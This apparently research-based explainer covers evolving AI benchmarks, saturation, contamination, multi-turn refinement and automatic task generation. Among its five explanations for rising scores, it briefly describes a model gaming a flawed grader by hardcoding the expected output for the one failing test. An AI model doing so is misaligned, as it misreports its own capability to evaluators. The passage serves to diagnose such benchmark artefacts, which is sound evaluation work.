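# Evolving benchmarks and multi-turn feedback: do refinement gains reflect capability or benchmark artefacts?

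## What are evolving benchmarks, and why might scores rise with feedback?

A benchmark is a set of tasks for comparing AI models, with a fixed way of marking the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to track the field's progress. An evolving benchmark is one whose tasks change over time. In newer designs, AI models do much of the rewriting, turning old tasks into harder ones. Many tests also give a model feedback on a failed answer and let it try again, which usually raises its score. The model may be good at learning from criticism, but the rise could also have several more mundane explanations.

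### Tasks, graders and pass rates

Usage varies, but this section uses the definitions in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and testers normally run several because a model's output varies from run to run. A grader scores the result, and can be a program, a second AI model working from a list of criteria, or a person. The pass rate is the share of trials that the grader accepts, so a first-try pass rate of 50% means that the model solved half the tasks on its first attempt.

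*BenchEvolver* (2026), a system for rewriting programming tasks, represents each task as four parts, (S, C, T, E). S is the problem statement in ordinary language, C is a reference program that solves it, T is a hidden set of tests, and E is the harness, the software that runs a submitted program against the tests. An attempt counts as a success only if it passes every test in T, so any fault in T directly affects the score.

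Such faults can greatly distort a score. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found problems with the evaluation, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". After repairs, the same model scored 95%, though some of the gain came from a less restrictive setup around the model.

### Why benchmarks wear out

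Scores on a fixed set of tasks tend to rise until the leading models cluster near the top, which is usually called saturation. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is a current example. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, PhD experts answer 65% of the questions correctly, and skilled non-experts with web access answer 34%. On 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the leaderboard in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* with 95.45%, and the top seventeen models were within about three points of each other. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50.25% on the same leaderboard. Vals AI, which tests models independently of their developers, no longer runs the benchmark on new releases. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists both GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, which its designers meant to be the last test of its kind, under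 "Legacy Evaluations".

A high score isn't quite enough for saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, ask for two things: nobody can statistically tell the top models apart, and those models are close to the highest score that the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first holds, they speak of stagnation, which a better generation of models may end. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the noise one would expect from a test of n questions:

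R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ), with m = √n

S = exp(−R²)

S runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means the gap can't be distinguished from noise. In the Vals AI figures, the best score is 0.9545 and the fifth-best is 0.9394, a gap of about three questions. With n = 198, m is about 14, R is 0.18 and S is 0.97, which falls in the "very high" band.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined were highly saturated, but that count depends on how the index treats test-set size. They use √n instead of n to stop huge test sets from dominating. With n, the GPQA index drops to about 0.64, or "moderate". When they checked the effect of switching between the two, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the ranking from most to least saturated barely changed. The index also measures only how tightly the top models cluster, so a benchmark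 on which they all do equally badly can score high too. Still, on either version the GPQA gap is smaller than its standard error, so a buyer who picked the first model over the fifth on that basis would be choosing almost at random.

If the tasks were sound and the models really can do them, saturation means the test has served its purpose and people can move on.

Scores can also rise through contamination, when test items get into the training data and the score partly measures memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to giving students the exam questions and solutions beforehand. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from public Python projects, and a model has to write a fix for each. OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination, and for some tasks each model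 could reproduce the original human fix or details of the problem word for word. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

More blatant cases have turned up since. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) by giving them a test question and letting them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered and then wrote the next questions in the test set, in order, with the correct answers, though none of these appeared in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, including a typo in one of the reference solutions. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, its average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. This correction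 is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions anyway, but two of the other three models lost less than two points under it.

The traditional defence is to keep test questions secret. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test sets, but only four of their 60 benchmarks had private ones, so this is weak evidence. Even if secrecy keeps questions out of the training data, it doesn't help when they have become too easy.

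New tasks would help with both problems, but they are expensive for people to write, which is why automatic generation is appealing. *BenchEvolver* notes that leading models now solve over 99% of the easy problems in the newest part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and over 90% on average across difficulty levels. The system takes an existing problem (a seed task) and has a model change the solution until the old method no longer works. It then builds a new statement and new tests around the changed solution to produce an evolved task. The evolved task stays in the collection only if a chosen group of models, the target panel, fails it more often than the seed task. The benchmark's contents therefore depend on what the panel fails, which affects how any later score on it should be interpreted.

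### A task with a second chance

In the simplest tests, the model answers once and a grader marks the answer. A feedback variant of the same task lets the model revise its answer after receiving a specified type of feedback.

Here is a small invented example. The statement asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list of whole numbers, and promises that every list holds at least two distinct values. On the first turn the model writes:

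```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]
```

This sorts the list and takes the second-to-last number. For [4, 9, 7] it returns 7, which is right. For [5, 5, 3] it returns 5, which is wrong because the two fives are the same value.

On the second turn the harness reports the failed test: for the input [5, 5, 3] the expected output was 3, and the program returned 5. On the third turn the model sends a corrected version:

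```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]
```

Here `set` removes the duplicates before sorting, and all the hidden tests pass. The task moves from "failed" to "solved", and over a few hundred such tasks the benchmark score rises from the first attempt to the second.

The harness could have sent back more or less information than this. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) varies the amount of feedback a model gets. Its 1,000 problems include law essays as well as mathematics. Each comes with a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, about ten on average, and a second AI model marks the answer against it. In self-refinement, the model isn't told what is wrong and has to decide whether to keep revising. In guided refinement, the next message names the checklist items that the answer missed. An intermediate setting gives the model some of the items and leaves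 it to work out the rest. For the little function above, a guided message might read "the program does not ignore repeated values", which is arguably a bigger hint than the failed test was.

### Five explanations for a rise

Suppose the score on a feedback variant goes up from turn to turn. There are at least five things that could be behind it.

1. The model used the feedback. It saw that [5, 5, 3] should give 3, worked out that repeated values were the trouble and repaired the general fault. This is what most people will take a rising score to mean.

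2. The model had more attempts. Say it writes the correct version half the time anyway, depending on the luck of the run. Two independent tries then give it a 75% chance of at least one success, and three give it 87.5%, whether or not anyone reports a failed test. Anthropic describes this as having more "shots on goal".

3. The feedback contained the answer or the grading criteria. A message that said "remove the repeats before sorting" would be most of the solution, and the model would only have to type it in. Guided refinement carries a milder form of this risk, because the criteria in the message come from the same checklist that will mark the next answer.

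4. The testers had chosen the tasks because models had just failed them. Imagine 100 tasks, each of which a model solves 70% of the time. On any given day it fails about 30. Make a benchmark of those 30, and the model's score on record is zero. Ask again, and about 21 come out right, although the model is exactly what it was before. Anyone who reuses the old failures as the first-turn score will credit that rebound to the feedback.

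5. The model fitted its answer to a flawed grader. If [5, 5, 3] happens to be the only test with repeats, the model can keep its wrong program, add a line that returns 3 for that one list, and pass.

A grader can also reject programs that work. OpenAI gives the example of a SWE-bench Verified task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so many valid fixes crash with an import error. In the ordinary version of the benchmark, the model doesn't see the tests and has no way to learn the required name. If a feedback variant returned the error message, the model could rename its function and pass on the next turn. The score would rise even though the first program might already have fixed the problem.

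More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the record of a single task is often not enough to tell them apart. The corrected function above would look the same whether the model reasoned from the failed test or had better luck on its second try. Telling these apart requires a comparison run, such as blind resampling, in which the model gets the original question again without seeing its failed attempt or any feedback.

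### Two meanings of capability

Whether a rise in scores reflects capability also depends on what "capability" means. It could mean solving a task from the statement alone, or solving it with a specified kind of help, such as up to two reports of a failed test with the expected output. A model might solve 40% of a benchmark alone and 70% with that help. Both figures would be correct, but saying only that "the model solves 70% of the tasks" would be misleading because it leaves out the help.

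Solving a problem with help can be as much of an achievement as solving it alone. A programmer with a good set of tests gets reports of failed tests automatically, and so does a model working for that programmer. Requests for revision are also common in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues count them in about 10% of the 159,134 queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The problem is help that only someone who already has the answer could give. A model that succeeds once it knows which marking criteria it missed shows that it can follow specific instructions, which is useful, but nobody can write those instructions for a problem that is still unsolved.

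Extra attempts are a similar case. Anthropic notes that for some purposes, proposing many solutions is fine as long as one works. Someone or something then has to identify the working solution. The grader does this in a benchmark, but there may be no grader outside it.

An artefact is a change in score that comes from how the test was built or run, not from what the model can do. What counts as an artefact therefore depends partly on which meaning of capability is used. Under either meaning, a rebound on tasks picked because the model failed them is an artefact, and so is a program that passes only because the tests have a gap. Gains from extra attempts or revealed criteria would inflate a claim about what the model can do alone, but they can legitimately support a claim about what it can do with help, if the claim says what help was given.

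## How are benchmark tasks generated and evolved automatically?

A language model can write a plausible exam question in seconds, but a benchmark task also needs a correct answer key, and its difficulty should come from the work involved rather than from confusing wording. A correct key is hard to produce when the model writing the task is no better than the models being tested, because it may well answer its own hard questions incorrectly. Generation methods differ mainly in where they get the answer and how they find what models can't do.

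### Rules that compute the answer

*DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) generates questions without a language model. Given a type of task and some complexity settings, its generator draws a random graph, works out the answer from it and then describes the graph in words. In the arithmetic version, the lowest nodes hold random numbers from 1 to 10, and each higher node applies an operation such as addition or squaring to the nodes below it. A very small graph might produce the answer 49 and the question "a is 3, b is 4, c is the sum of a and b, d is the square of c. What is d?"

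To make a question harder, one asks for a deeper tree (more steps in a row) or a wider one, or adds extra links and irrelevant descriptions. Memorised answers are useless because nearly every question is new. For a tree of depth d and width w, with k possible operations and n possible starting values, two independent draws match with probability

P = 1 / (k^a × n^b), where a = (w^(d−1) − 1)/(w − 1) and b = w^(d−1)

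Here a is the number of operations in the tree and b is the number of starting values. With k = 6, n = 10, d = 4 and w = 2, a is 7 and b is 8, so P is about one in 28 trillion.

Models from 2023 did worse as the graphs grew. Three of them (phi-1.5, WizardMath-13B and Xwin-13B) did poorly even though their developers had claimed large gains on existing benchmarks, which made Zhu and colleagues suspect contamination or low-quality training data. The answer key is very reliable, but the generator covers only seven kinds of task, such as arithmetic, formal logic and finding paths through a network. Tasks such as writing a law essay can't be represented as graphs.

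### Rewriting existing items

Wang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Self-Evolving*, started from items that people had already written and checked. They split each item into a context, a question and an answer, then changed at least one of these to make a new item. They defined six operations for doing this and illustrated them with a problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. In the original problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18 a day.

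| Operation | New version | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question alternating | She also uses two eggs a day for an omelette. What does she earn in a week? | $98 |
| Question complicating | How many days does she need to save $100? | 6 |
| Context paraphrasing | Same facts in other words | unchanged |
| Context noising | Her cows also give milk, which she keeps | unchanged |
| Polarity reversing | 20 eggs, five eaten, $2.50 each | $27.50 |
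| Sub-ability question | What steps does the calculation require? | Count the eggs for sale, then multiply by the price |

GPT-4 both generated and filtered the new items. It first attempted each original question, and the system dropped those it got wrong, which were nearly 9% of the total. It then wrote a new version of each remaining question with an answer and a deliberately wrong alternative. Finally, it had to accept the right answer and reject the wrong one, and about 22% of the items failed this check. Wang and colleagues then reviewed 155 new items that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly and found 147 of them (94.8%) accurate. Flawed items should be more common among those a model gets wrong, so the accuracy rate for the full set may be somewhat higher, although the researchers were evaluating their own work.

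On GSM8K, ChatGPT fell from 93% to 61% when the question changed or needed more steps. Paraphrasing questions or adding irrelevant facts made little difference across the datasets. GPT-4 fell from 100% to 85%, but the 100% was guaranteed because the filter had kept only items that GPT-4 had just solved. The new items offered some protection against contamination. A small Llama 2 model trained directly on the evaluation questions had a smaller lead over the version without that training on the rewritten questions than on the originals.

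GPT-4 still had to work out each new answer by its own reasoning, though it could refer to the original solution. This loosely limits how hard the generated tasks can be. The method can produce variants that weaker models get wrong, and some that GPT-4 itself gets wrong, but the supplied answers to tasks far beyond GPT-4's ability would not be trustworthy.

### Searching for difficult topics

A generator could also look for subjects on which models are weak, instead of altering questions one by one. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, built such a search. The input is a broad field such as history, and the output is a set of questions on the topics that score best against a stated goal. An "evaluator" model runs the loop:

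1. It proposes several topics after reading a list of earlier topics with the accuracy on each, such as "Important events in WWII, 0.9" and "history of science, 0.7".
2. The system removes topics that don't matter enough, for instance those with few Wikipedia page views.
3. The evaluator retrieves articles on each remaining topic and writes a small set of questions and answers from them.
4. A "candidate" model answers without seeing the articles, and its accuracy goes onto the list for the next round.

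The final choice of topic c maximises a weighted sum:

J(c) = Novelty + β₁ × Difficulty + β₂ × Separability

Difficulty is 1 minus the best model's accuracy. Separability is the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those predicted from their scores on older benchmarks, so a topic scores high if the models rank differently on it than predicted.

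Li and colleagues call the articles "privileged information" because only the evaluator has them. With the articles, GPT-4 could write questions that it could not have answered reliably from memory. In mathematics, the evaluator writes Python code with each question and takes the code's output as the answer, while the candidates cannot use Python. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from doing arithmetic without code, which matters less for a model that normally has a code interpreter.

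The best model's accuracy was 22% lower than on human-made benchmarks. Gemini Pro, then among the strongest models on history, did worse than some much smaller models on the Permian Extinction and on Fordism. A search over many small question sets will also turn up topics on which a model scored poorly just by chance, so a result like this should be tested on new questions before anyone relies on it.

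### Fixing the answer before the question

Using Python works because running a calculation is easier than doing it without code. More generally, a generator can take an answer from a trusted source and write a question that it answers.

Human labels are one such source. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a goal written in plain language into a benchmark of 200 items. The goal might be to test whether a model can follow one speaker while others talk over them. The system splits the goal into subtasks, searches for datasets that people have already annotated, and turns individual samples into questions. Reviewers checked the answers in 16 such benchmarks and found that 96% to 100% were correct in each. However, the reviewers were assisted by GPT-6.1 Sol, which had also built the items.

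*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents, meaning models that act through software tools. It extends τ²-Bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company and passes if the company's database ends up in the right state. Task writers usually write the customer's story first and then work out which tools the agent should call. TASTE works out the tool calls first and then writes the story. It takes an environment with its tools and some example sequences of tool calls, and produces a set of complete tasks.

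A simple statistical model proposes sequences of tool calls based on which tool tends to follow the previous two. A language model labels each sequence as plausible or implausible (an implausible one might change a reservation after cancelling it), and the statistical model updates based on these labels. After 3,000 rounds, 86.7% of the airline sequences were judged valid, compared with 6.7% when tools were picked at random. The system samples 2,000 sequences, groups similar ones and keeps a typical member of each group. Language models then write a customer's story and database records to fit each remaining sequence. A verifier agent checks that each task has a solution by attempting it, with a scrambled and incomplete list of the correct tool calls as hints.

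The system makes a task harder only after the task has passed this check. The customer becomes vaguer or gives wrong details, and the database gains decoys such as a fully booked flight on the right route, but the correct tool sequence stays the same. With GPT-5.2 simulating the customer, Gemini 3 Flash scored 82% to 94% on a corrected version of τ²-Bench and 55% to 61% on the new tasks. A measure of how many distinct tool combinations the tasks require rose by up to 111%. Qwen-32B, however, did slightly better on the new telecoms tasks than on the old ones. Keren and colleagues inspected all 15 tasks that no agent had solved and judged them all valid. The whole set cost $725 to generate.

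### Evolving the solution first

Programming tasks suit this reversal particularly well, since a program can calculate the correct output for any input. A statement-first generator writes a new statement S and then has to find a correct reference program C to go with it. In *BenchEvolver*, the order is

C → C′ → (S′, C′, T′, E)

where a prime marks a new version, T is the hidden tests and E is the harness, which stays the same. The input is a seed task that the target panel mostly solves, and the output is up to three evolved tasks. For each seed, the system does the following:

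1. **Measure the seed.** Every model in the target panel attempts it four times. With J models and K attempts each, the pass rate is the number of successes divided by J × K, and the system converts this into a difficulty level.
2. **Mutate the program.** A model receives the parent program, notes on earlier attempts and typical errors of the target models. It has to make one main algorithmic change that defeats the parent's method.
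3. **Write the statement.** The system runs C′ to get sample outputs, and a model describes the task that C′ solves. The prompt forbids hints about the algorithm and asks for explicit limits on every input, along with a rule for breaking ties.
4. **Write the tests.** A model writes a program that produces small, medium, large and stress-test inputs. The outputs of C′ become the expected answers.
5. **Cross-check.** Independent solvers work from the statement, and the system looks for disagreements with C′.
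6. **Measure the evolved task.** The panel makes four attempts per model again.
7. **Accept or reject.** The task must be at least one difficulty level above the seed and no easier than its parent. A judge model must also find that the difficulty isn't artificial, as it would be with ambiguous wording or an obscure input format.
8. **Remember.** The outcome goes into memory, with the reasons for any rejection. An accepted task becomes the parent for the next attempt.

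The loop runs at most ten times per seed and stops after four attempts in a row without an accepted task. A second memory, shared across all seeds, discourages the system from reusing the same algorithmic idea. Each of the two main panels had two models, so a pass rate is based on eight attempts and can only change in steps of 12.5 points, which is coarse for deciding which task is harder.

The cross-check is essential because running C′ only shows what C′ does. If the statement describes something slightly different, a solver who follows the statement will fail. For LiveCodeBench problems, the system checks C′ against two other sources of outputs, both based on the statement alone. One is a simple but slow brute-force program that tries every possibility, and the other is a model that works out the sample outputs without running code. If the three disagree, the system repairs whichever part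 seems to be at fault, up to three times, before rejecting the task. The brute-force program then runs on the hidden tests too, but it often can't finish the large ones. The system doesn't reject the task for this, so the expected answers for the largest inputs can come from C′ alone.

Brute force rarely works for SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming functions. For this benchmark, a model attempts the task three times from the statement, and its best program must pass at least half of the tests, which is a fairly low bar. The developers present this check as a way to catch incomplete statements and acknowledge that a model checking its own task may share the reference program's blind spots.

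### One problem before and after

The appendix of *BenchEvolver* includes a LiveCodeBench problem called Copy Arrays. The solver receives a list of numbers and a permitted range for each position, and must count the lists that stay within those ranges and have the same differences between neighbours as the original. In an invented example, the original is [2, 3], the first entry may be anything from 1 to 7, and the second must be 3 or 4. The second entry must be 1 more than the first, so the valid lists are [2, 3] and [3, 4].

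Every valid list is the original with some constant d added to every entry. Each position allows an unbroken range of values for d, and the answer is the size of the overlap between these ranges. One pass through the list is enough, even with 100,000 entries.

The evolved problem, XOR-Linked Sequence, replaces subtraction with XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their bits differ. Since 2 is 10 in binary and 3 is 11, their XOR is 1. A valid list must now have the same XOR between neighbours as the original list. With the same ranges as before, the valid lists are [2, 3] and [5, 4], so the first entry can be 2 or 5, but not 3 or 4.

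This gap breaks the old method. If x is the new list's first entry and p is the XOR (⊕) of the original list's first and i-th entries, the new list's i-th entry is x ⊕ p. The values of x that keep this entry within range can form several separate intervals, so comparing the ends of two ranges isn't enough. The solver has to build x one binary digit at a time and keep track of which limits still matter. The constraints printed in the appendix also allow an empty list, which has no first entry, so this showcase problem could still be improved.

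In a second example, the seed task is to find the largest value that appears exactly once in a list. Its first descendant applies the same problem to many different stretches of a list, and the next one applies it to paths through a tree.

### How well solution-first evolution works

*BenchEvolver* tested its design by running three versions of it on the same 65 LiveCodeBench seeds, with GPT-5.4-mini writing the tasks in all three. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether the accepted tasks were valid.

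| Version | Seeds that produced an accepted task | Accepted tasks judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| Statement first | 29 of 65 | 79.3% |
| No memory | 37 of 65 | 86.2% |
| Full system | 45 of 65 | 97.7% |

The 18-point gap in validity is large, and the full system also produced usable tasks from more seeds. But removing only the memory lowers validity by over 11 points, so the order of writing isn't the only thing that helps. The 97.7% is also the best result among the writer models tested. Validity on LiveCodeBench was 89.9% with Gemini 3 Flash and 93.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. All these figures depend on one judge model's verdicts.

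Six competitive programmers, who did not know which problems were seeds and which were evolved, reviewed 207 evolved problems and rated them harder than the seeds (3.21 against 1.83 on a five-point scale) and slightly clearer. In 95.6% of the lineages, the evolved problems needed at least one kind of algorithm or data structure that the seed did not.

The developers then assembled LiveCodeBench-Plus, a benchmark of 91 problems. They evolved medium and hard seeds into 90 new problems, had people review them, and kept those with a quality score of at least 3 out of 5 and an average pass rate between 5% and 75% across eight models. They added 27 difficult original problems to the 64 that remained. Scores range from 27.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 62.6% for GPT-5.5. Because the developers used the same eight models' pass rates to help select the problems, these scores are an imperfect measure of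 the benchmark's difficulty.

Before the final filtering, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the panel for the hard seeds, scored 45 and 40 points lower on the evolved tasks than on the seeds. Outside the panel, GPT-5.5 dropped 35 points, DeepSeek V4 Pro 60, and Qwen 3.7 Max only 16. The added difficulty evidently isn't just due to quirks of the two panel models, but its size depends a lot on the model.

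The training experiment tests whether models can learn from the evolved tasks. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, served as both writer and target. Starting from seed problems it solved in all five attempts, it produced 586 evolved problems that it solved only some of the time. The developers then trained copies of the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding programs that passed all the tests, and evaluated the copies on held-out problems.

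| Training problems | LiveCodeBench v6 Hard | LiveCodeBench-Pro Easy | Evolved problems from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 64.6% | 30.5% |
| 880 seeds | 45.1% | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| 586 evolved | 47.6% | 71.8% | 38.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 72.9% | 37.3% |

The developers report a 70.7% larger gain from the combined set than from the seeds alone on the first benchmark. The gains were 8.7 and 5.1 points, a difference of about three problems out of 80. Each figure is the best result reached during training, averaged over only two runs, and the combined set had more problems than either of the others. Still, training on the evolved problems gave better results than training on the seeds on all three tests, even though there were fewer evolved problems, which would be surprising if most of them were broken.

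### Revising a task until the solver fails

Scientific data analysis has no reference program to mutate, and a wrong analysis often runs without an error message. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the behaviour of solvers to guide task generation. It takes a field, an existing benchmark and the published literature as input, and produces a question with data files and an exact answer.

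Planning happens on two levels. A concept names the scientific domain, the data type and the operations the solver should have to perform. A recipe specifies how to turn the concept into a task: which data to fetch or simulate, how to compute and verify the answer, and what the question should leave out. In one simple example, the concept is to predict a crystal's structure from the sizes of its ions by computing two ratios. The recipe puts the ion sizes and the classification rules into two files and leaves out the formulas. In the finished task, the solver has to identify the structural class of the compound CsPbBr₃, and the answer is "distorted perovskite".

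For many tasks, the generator simulates the data so that it can build the answer into them. In one task, the solver has to identify the most essential gene in an experiment that disables genes one at a time. The generator adds a distortion that makes other genes look more important than they are, and the solver has to correct for it.

The agent builds the task and three independent solver trials attempt it. A judge model then reads the solvers' work and the correct answer, checks whether the task has a unique answer that the data support, and rates it easy if all the trials succeed, moderate if some do and hard if none do. Unless the task is both verifiable and hard, the agent receives the judge's comments and revises the recipe. After four failed recipe revisions in a row, it revises the concept as well. This continues for up to ten rounds, including the first. The agent then writes a summary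 of what worked, which later concepts can draw on.

One revision changed the short barcodes that laboratories attach to molecules before sequencing. In the first version the barcodes had no errors, so counting the distinct ones gave the number of molecules. The revision added misread letters, which real sequencers also produce, so a single molecule could appear under several similar barcodes. All three trials counted each variant as a separate molecule and got the wrong answer. This seems like a good change, since it tests something a working biologist would have to notice.

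Kim and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to generate 50 tasks in each of three fields, and GPT-5.6 Sol to generate another 50 in each. In computational biology, ten models averaged 79.8% on the human-made benchmark and 57.4% on the Opus tasks, a fall of 22.4 points. In materials science, they fell 25.5 points, from 95.7% to 70.2%. These are the headline figures, but the falls on the GPT-5.6 Sol tasks were smaller, at 5.7 points in computational biology and 18.1 in materials science. The biology comparison is rougher than the materials science one because its scores on the human-made benchmark come from a public leaderboard, where many models ran with different or unreported settings.

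Each generator also served as the solver whose failures shaped its tasks. In materials science, Opus 4.8 scored 62% on its own tasks and 88% on those from GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75% on its own and 85% on those from Opus. Part of the difficulty is therefore probably specific to the solver used to shape the tasks, although the pattern doesn't hold for GPT-5.6 Sol in biology.

The tasks also became outdated quickly. Claude Opus 5 averaged 82% on the sets that Opus 4.8 had made, while Opus 4.8 scored 62% on them. Replacing the tasks is affordable but not cheap. At $22 to $114 per question, 50 new tasks in one field would cost about $1,100 to $5,700.

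The evidence on quality is weaker. The judges, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had also written the tasks, and they gave the generated sets higher average scores than the human-made ones. The average combines usefulness, suitability for agents and verifiability, and verifiability matters most for an answer key. In materials science, verifiability fell from 4.76 out of 5 on the human-made set to 3.49 for Opus and 3.93 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it rose in the other two fields.

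### Rewriting the generator itself

All the loops so far keep the task generator fixed. *MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) adds an outer loop that rewrites it. The inner loop generates new tasks with automatic graders from seed problems and runs Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 on them. The outer loop gives an agent the earlier versions of the generator with their tasks and results. The agent proposes changes to the generator's code, and a judge model picks one. The output is a new benchmark and an improved generator. The system aims for tasks on which the two models' scores are low on average but far apart.

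The researchers tried this on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 90% on the originals. When they prompted a model for new problems without using test results, DeepSeek scored 100%, so the "evolved" set was easier than the original. Its score fell to 82% on problems from the inner loop with a fixed generator, and to 32% on problems from the full system. Much of the added difficulty clearly comes from measuring what models fail.

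Claude Opus 5 then compared each task with its seed and checked whether the task was a reasonable variant, tested the intended ability and had a robust grader. In the final round, 70% of the tasks passed all three checks, compared with an average of under 50% across rounds.

### Feedback on the task and feedback on the answer

Papers on evolving benchmarks use "feedback" and "refinement" for two different processes. In AutoSciBench, the agent that builds the task revises it using the judge's comments. The solvers never see those comments, and they start each trial from scratch. In a feedback variant, the task stays fixed, and the answering model receives the comments and revises its answer.

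The earlier function for the second-largest value failed on [5, 5, 3]. A task generator can use this failed test as evidence that models overlook repeated values, and the next version of the task may contain more traps of that sort. The solver can use the same test to debug its function.

The pass rate should normally fall over ten rounds of task revision, because the system is searching for failures, and rise over several turns of answer revision. A drop during task revision is not evidence that a model is bad at using criticism, because the model receives no criticism in that process.

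A developer might also apply both processes to the same benchmark, evolving tasks until a panel fails them and then letting models revise their answers over several turns. The generator's feedback then determines how many tasks start out unsolved, and therefore how much scores can improve through revision.

### What each method controls

| Method | Where correct answers come from | Where difficulty comes from | Coverage | What escapes control |
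|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs, Zhu and colleagues | Direct calculation | Size of the graph and distractions | Seven kinds of reasoning | Everything that isn't a graph |
| Rewriting, Wang and colleagues | GPT-4, which also checks them | Extra steps and altered facts | Same as the original dataset | Errors that GPT-4 can't see |
| Topic search, Li and colleagues | Articles and executed code | Topics with low accuracy | Topics that the user counts as important | Bad luck on small question sets |
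| Tool sequences first, Keren and colleagues | The chosen tool sequence | Vague customers and decoys | Sampled and grouped on purpose | How lifelike the customers are |
| Solution first, *BenchEvolver* | The evolved program | Failures of the target panel | Memory discourages repeated ideas | Large tests that brute force can't check |
| Task revision, Kim and colleagues | Code run on real or simulated data | Failure in three solver trials | Concepts from papers and old benchmarks | Weaknesses peculiar to one solver |
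| Generator revision, Chen and colleagues | A grader written for each task | Scores of two models | Whatever the search finds | Which skill the task ends up testing |

Selecting tasks that models fail makes a benchmark harder, but it also favours incorrect tasks. Almost every model fails a task with a wrong answer key, so pass rates alone can't distinguish a broken task from one that is hard but valid. BenchEvolver and TASTE therefore check validity before they measure or add difficulty, but any broken task that passes those checks has a good chance of staying in the benchmark.

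The skill being tested can also drift. In one of the seed tasks that Chen and colleagues used, the solver has to find a list of numbers that satisfies an equation. By the ninth round, this had evolved into a task where the solver receives a faulty checking program and has to find an input that fools it. The program's flaw showed only when three separate conditions held. The new task is a reasonable test of code auditing, but a lower score on it doesn't mean that the model has got worse at the original problem, or even that the original problem has got harder.

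## Are the harder tasks sound, or are many of them broken?

A task is broken if a correct answer can be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong, the statement is ambiguous or the tests are faulty. Even if only a few per cent of generated tasks are broken, selecting the tasks that models fail can make the share much higher in the finished benchmark.

### How selection concentrates errors

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidate tasks, of which 50 (5%) are broken. The target panel fails 10% of the sound tasks and 90% of the broken ones. It passes the other broken tasks by luck or by making the same mistake as the answer key. The generator keeps only the tasks the panel fails, which are 95 of the 950 sound tasks and 45 of the 50 broken ones. The resulting benchmark has 140 tasks, and 32% of them are broken.

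More generally, let b be the broken share of the candidates, and let the panel fail a share f₁ of the broken tasks and f₂ of the sound ones. The broken share of the benchmark is then

b × f₁ / (b × f₁ + (1 − b) × f₂)

What matters most is the ratio f₁/f₂, which is 9 in this example. Selection multiplies the odds that a task is broken by that ratio, from 1 to 19 among the candidates to 9 to 19 in the benchmark. A stronger panel makes things worse, because it fails fewer of the sound tasks:

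| Sound tasks the panel fails | Sound tasks kept | Broken tasks kept | Broken share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 45 | 9% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 2% | 19 | 45 | 70% |

So a generator that was good enough for last year's models could produce benchmarks made up mostly of broken tasks for this year's models, unless its sound tasks get harder as fast as the models improve.

These numbers are invented, but several audits have found the same effect in real benchmarks. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to the leading models of January 2025 and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' failures. One arithmetic problem stated that there were 14 bags of cookies and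 then asked how many bags there were, but the answer key gave the answer as 2. In a sample of 300 of GSM8K's school mathematics questions, the researchers removed 26 and corrected the answer to another. Those 27 questions were 9% of the sample, while the best models were failing only about 5% of GSM8K.

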